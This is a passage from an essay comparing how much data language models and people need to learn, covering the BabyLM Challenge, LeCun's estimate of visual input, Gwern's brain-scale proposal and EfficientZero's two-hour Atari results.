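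To make what a model learns permanent, a developer has to change its weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, which Brown and colleagues say typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Models can also learn less from fine-tuning than from the same information in a prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two methods in a controlled test, using invented datasets so that models could not already know the contents. Models either received the information in the prompt or were fine-tuned on it, then answered questions that required some inference. In some cases they generalised better from the prompt. For example, a fine-tuned model may learn a relation in one direction and fail to state it in the other.

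The paper's remedy is to let a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and add these to the fine-tuning data, which improved the results. This partly answers Sutton's objection, because what a model infers in context can become part of its weights. But someone still has to organise a separate round of training, whereas people learn as they go.

### The criticisms of 2016 and 2018 after GPT-3

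Marcus claimed that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. This stopped being true within about two years, when GPT-3 learned from such definitions without any special component for abstract relations. Marcus also claimed that networks generalise well only to cases that fall between their training examples. The ARC-AGI results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of this claim, although nobody outside the companies knows how closely their training puzzles resembled the test.

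ARC-AGI-3 is the nearest modern equivalent of Lake's Frostbite challenge, because the learner plays an unfamiliar game for a short time and is compared with people. Unlike Frostbite, it doesn't require quick reactions. The learners are also very different, since the DQN started from nothing, while Astra had been through pre-training and much else before its first move. But a defender of language models can now use Lake's own argument that people learn quickly because they never start from scratch.

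Lake accepts much of this in later work with Irie. The handwriting networks they reviewed practiced learning from few examples in episodes designed for that purpose, while GPT-3 got its practice from 300 billion tokens of text that wasn't written to teach that skill.

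## How the need for data compares with a person's

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, calculate that this adds up to 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Patel estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

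| Learner | Training text | Multiple of a person's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 1,500 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Patel says models need close to a million times as much data as a person, which is right only at the top of the range. Even at lower estimates, increasing model size alone would still leave a large gap. Patel estimates from Hoffmann's formula that an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the data, which would reduce a 200,000-fold gap to 20,000-fold.

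These ratios overstate the difference in sample efficiency because the model and the person don't end up knowing the same amount. Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a mediocre language model of 2024 had broader knowledge than any living person. Some of those trillions of tokens went toward that breadth. A fairer test would be to train a model on as much text as a child gets and measure how well it does.

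### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge has run such a test every year since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track, or 10 million in Strict-Small. A child hears roughly 10 million words in the first two to five years. More than half of the text supplied in the first round was transcribed or scripted speech. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

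| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | close to 90% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Best Strict entry, 2023 | 100 million words | 86% |
| Best Strict-Small entry, 2023 | 10 million words | 80% |
| Ten leading Strict-Small entries, 2026 | 10 million words, about ten passes | 67–73% |

On BLiMP, a model trained on a child's quantity of text beat Llama 2, which was trained on more than 10,000 times as much. This mostly shows that BLiMP measures little of what Llama 2 learned. On GLUE, a set of reading tasks for which the small models got extra training, Llama 2 still beat the overall winner, by 84 per cent to 78.

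The winner, ELC-BERT, had also read its 100 million words more than 450 times. For the smaller track it read 10 million words over 2,000 times, or 20 billion words in total. Since 2025 the organisers have capped the total words read, counting repeats, at ten times the word budget. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that a child is unlikely to encounter every input hundreds of times, although Gwern notes that some children will watch the same video that often. The cap probably explains part of the drop in the table's last row. The organisers have also rewritten the test software since 2023, and they now judge entrants on an average of nine measures, including BLiMP.

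The most popular idea in the first round was to imitate childhood by arranging the text from easy to hard. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried some version of this, mostly without success. Changes to the network's design and to the training task worked better. Most of the top models learned by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-style models predict each word only from the text before it. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained to do both.

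It is unclear whether larger models do better. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, some teams did better with larger models and others did well with very small ones, and Warstadt and colleagues asked for more controlled studies. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong relationship between the amount of computing used in training and the average score. But computing increases with the number of passes over the data as well as the number of parameters, and after the organisers capped the passes, the relationship largely disappeared in the two text-only tracks. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new cap.

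The organisers considered testing models on GLUE with prompts alone, without worked examples or extra training, but decided against it because models trained on so little text don't reliably learn in context. Warstadt and colleagues report that the 2023 baseline models often scored no better than chance even with worked examples. The 2025 paper cites earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for what a person takes in by adulthood, and people can learn a word from its definition long before then. The quick learning that answers Marcus's criticism therefore still depends on more text than any child gets.

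Progress on the smallest budget looks slow in the 2026 round. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the Strict-Small leaderboard as it stood on 8 September. Their own entry led with an average of 42.25, and the best entry from anyone else averaged 41.80. The average combines different kinds of measures and isn't a percentage of human ability. On questions about everyday physical actions, the ten leading entries scored between 36 and 41 per cent, while guessing would score 37.5. They were also poor at keeping track of objects. If someone in a passage moves a key from a drawer to a box, a model can guess that the key is in the drawer because keys and drawers often occur together, and training on ordinary text does little to correct this.

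### Grammar from too little speech

BabyLM has become part of an old argument in linguistics. Noam Chomsky held that what children hear is consistent with endlessly many grammars, so they must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Steven Piantadosi replied in 2023 that language models refute this, since they learn grammar without any such constraints. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) conclude that the BabyLM results don't support this refutation, because models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level. They also conclude that the results don't prove Chomsky right.

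The models do worst on the constructions the argument is about. GPT-BERT scores 86 per cent on BLiMP, close to the human score, but BLiMP covers grammar that turns up in any large body of text. On a newer test of rarer constructions, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent and was barely above chance at forming questions. Training it on 50 million words didn't help with questions. Children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words by the estimate Bazin and colleagues use.

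The kind of text the models read also made surprisingly little difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children had the same BLiMP score as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. According to the retrospective, this suggests that children and language models learn in different ways, since children may use parts of the situation that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking to them.

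### Eyes, genes and prior knowledge

Perhaps children only seem to learn from little data because the counts include just words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued this in 2024 with a calculation. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. Over the 16,000 hours a child is awake in its first four years, they carry about 1.15 million gigabytes, or 57 times as much as 10 trillion tokens of text stored at 2 bytes each.

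LeCun's rate per fibre looks too high. Measurements in guinea pigs by Koch and colleagues in 2006 suggest about 10 bits a second, an eighth of his figure. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, and training sets have grown. With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 300,000 gigabytes through the eyes, and a 40-trillion-token training set takes up 80,000 gigabytes. The child has then received 4 times as much data as the training set contains, compared with the 170 times that LeCun's assumptions would give at that age. Allowing for how compressible text is raises the factor to about 15, but what a child sees is also repetitive, and one ought to allow for that too.

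A stronger objection to LeCun's argument than the arithmetic is that blind people miss nearly all of this data and are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Both groups still touch things, move about and learn what their actions do, so sensory experience may matter a great deal even if the quantity of data doesn't. The BabyLM competition hasn't settled whether it does. No model trained on images with captions beat the organisers' baseline models in 2024, but the 2025 organisers suspected that the ready-made image data they supplied was part of the reason.

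Another possible explanation for why people need less data is evolution, which some describe as humanity's pre-training. But as Patel points out, the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion base pairs at two bits each need less than one, and only 1 or 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely produced good settings for learning and good goals to learn by.

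This rules out inheriting large amounts of knowledge, but a short description can still save a learner a lot of data. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on 160 million tokens of non-linguistic patterns generated by simple random rules. The models then learned from real text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with ten times as much ordinary web text helped less. The gain is small next to a 200,000-fold gap, but the rules that produced it would take up almost no room in a genome.

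There is better evidence that people benefit from what they learn during their own lives. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then hid the cues that players normally rely on. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, scattered distracting ones around and disguised which surfaces would bear weight. When the main cues were hidden together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Many players moved about almost at random and relied on memorising what had worked. A learning program tested on a smaller version did about as well without most of the same cues, because it had never used them. Much of the human advantage at a new game therefore comes from knowing beforehand that ladders are for climbing and spikes are bad, as Lake and colleagues had argued about Frostbite.

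Patel argues that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain why models need more data than people, because even a pre-trained model needs more examples and practice to learn a new skill than an educated adult does. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want to add, and a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times in reinforcement learning. A trained programmer can learn another programming language with far less instruction. Models can learn an unfamiliar notation from a prompt, so the objection applies mainly to skills that they must retain and use reliably without instructions in the prompt.

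Driving shows how hard it is to compare people and machines fairly. A teenager needs about 20 or 30 hours of practice, while self-driving companies need millions of miles, but the teenager has also had 16 years of seeing and moving. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts this but replies that no known learning program could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after a varied 18-year upbringing in games, videos and books. Byrnes thinks that if such a program existed, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what the companies do now.

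Network size may be part of the answer to Byrnes. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, whereas the brain has over 100 trillion connections. A network that has to fit on the car's computer is too small to benefit from the data savings of a large network. But nobody has tested this by trying a large network.

### A brain as a very large network

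Gwern's essay proposes that people need less data than language models mostly because brains are larger. A brain has around 100 trillion parameters, if each connection between brain cells counts as one, and learns from perhaps 200 million tokens of language. That is 500,000 parameters per token, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens.

Gwern again starts from the idea that an ordinary language model can lower its loss by memorising, so it never has to learn deeply. The essay's example of how a network could get beyond memorising is "grokking", an effect seen in small networks trained on arithmetic. Such a network first memorises the sums it has seen and fails on all others. If training continues long enough, especially with strong regularisation, it sometimes switches to a general method and begins to get new sums right.

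Gwern suggests doing the same thing on purpose with language. The network would have 10 to 100 trillion parameters and train on a small, varied, carefully chosen set of text, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high and falls again. The high rate would push the network out of any solution made of memorised detail, and its size would give it a path to a better one. It would do badly on tests until late in training and would remember little of the text. Most people, similarly, can't recite a page they have just read, while a language model sometimes can, and Gwern observes that people with extraordinary memories often have trouble with abstraction.

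No one has trained such a model. In the closest experiments, by Kim and colleagues, increasing model size reduced the data needed by a factor of only about 1.5, while Gwern's proposal requires a factor in the thousands. The essay claims that the benefit only appears at sizes nobody has tried, which is possible but currently a guess.

Byrnes finds the story coherent but thinks it is wrong, because brains differ from language models in kind. They learn continually, they plan using a model of what their actions will do, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. In answer to a version of this argument, Gwern says that if the brain had a much better way of learning, the learning rules neuroscientists have proposed should show some sign of it, but in tests they do no better than the standard method for training networks, and usually worse. Human brains also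 look much like enlarged primate brains. This is decent evidence against a superior rule for adjusting connections, but weaker evidence about planning and continual learning, which depend on how the whole system is organised.

### Two hours of Atari

In games, a program's experience can be compared with a person's by counting hours of play, which avoids disputes over how to count words or sensory input. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. Its mean score was 2.43 times the human baseline, and its median was 1.29 times. It learns a model of the game, uses the model to look ahead before each move, and goes back over old play as that model improves. Schwarzer's program had passed the human average a year earlier.

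The averages combine very uneven results. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of the 26 games, sometimes by a wide margin. It scored 62,000 points at Asterix, where the human baseline was 8,500, but only 100 at Private Eye, where the baseline was about 70,000. People still beat every deep-learning program in the comparison on nine games, including Frostbite.

Most of those nine games have rewards that come long after the moves that earned them, or large spaces to explore. A player who recognises an igloo and a door has some idea what to try. A program without such knowledge has to find the reward by chance first, and until it does, neither looking ahead nor a larger network helps much. This fits what Dubey and colleagues found when they kept people from using such knowledge, and the results on ARC-AGI-3, where models trained on years of human writing needed fewer moves than people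 did.

Byrnes also objects to the two-hour figure, because a program that replays its experience and practises inside its own model of the game gets far more than two hours of training. People rehearse too, but they take in little else while going over yesterday's game. If an engineer is short of data, extra practice is a good way to save it. But it makes the program look like a better learner than it is when compared with a person, much as 450 readings of the same text did for ELC-BERT.

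### What the gap means for forecasts

AI could do a great deal of work even if it needs a lot of data to learn. Patel says nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. A model has to do this only once, and the cost is then spread over billions of sessions. Companies can also train models in advance for tasks that many people do, which make up a lot of office work. Inefficient learning matters more in jobs that regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and Patel counts software engineering among them.

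People who agree that current methods lack something still expect different things. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human-level AI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes expects that a much better method exists but hasn't been found, and that with it a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. He bases that estimate mainly on how much computing the brain is thought to do. Finding such a method would make progress sudden and hard to control. Byrnes sees the two positions as compatible, and neither the BabyLM scores nor the Atari scores can show how long it will take to find what is missing.

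The AI companies hope to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. In June 2026 Patel left open whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do that. The BabyLM leaderboard is a small piece of evidence that they can contribute. The leading entry in September came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous research system at Zhejiang University that read the literature, devised the methods and ran the experiments. It shortened passages to fit more into the word limit, and hid more nearby clues to make the model use earlier parts of the text. Yang and colleagues report that what the system learned from its first model raised the second model's score from 42.02 to 42.25.
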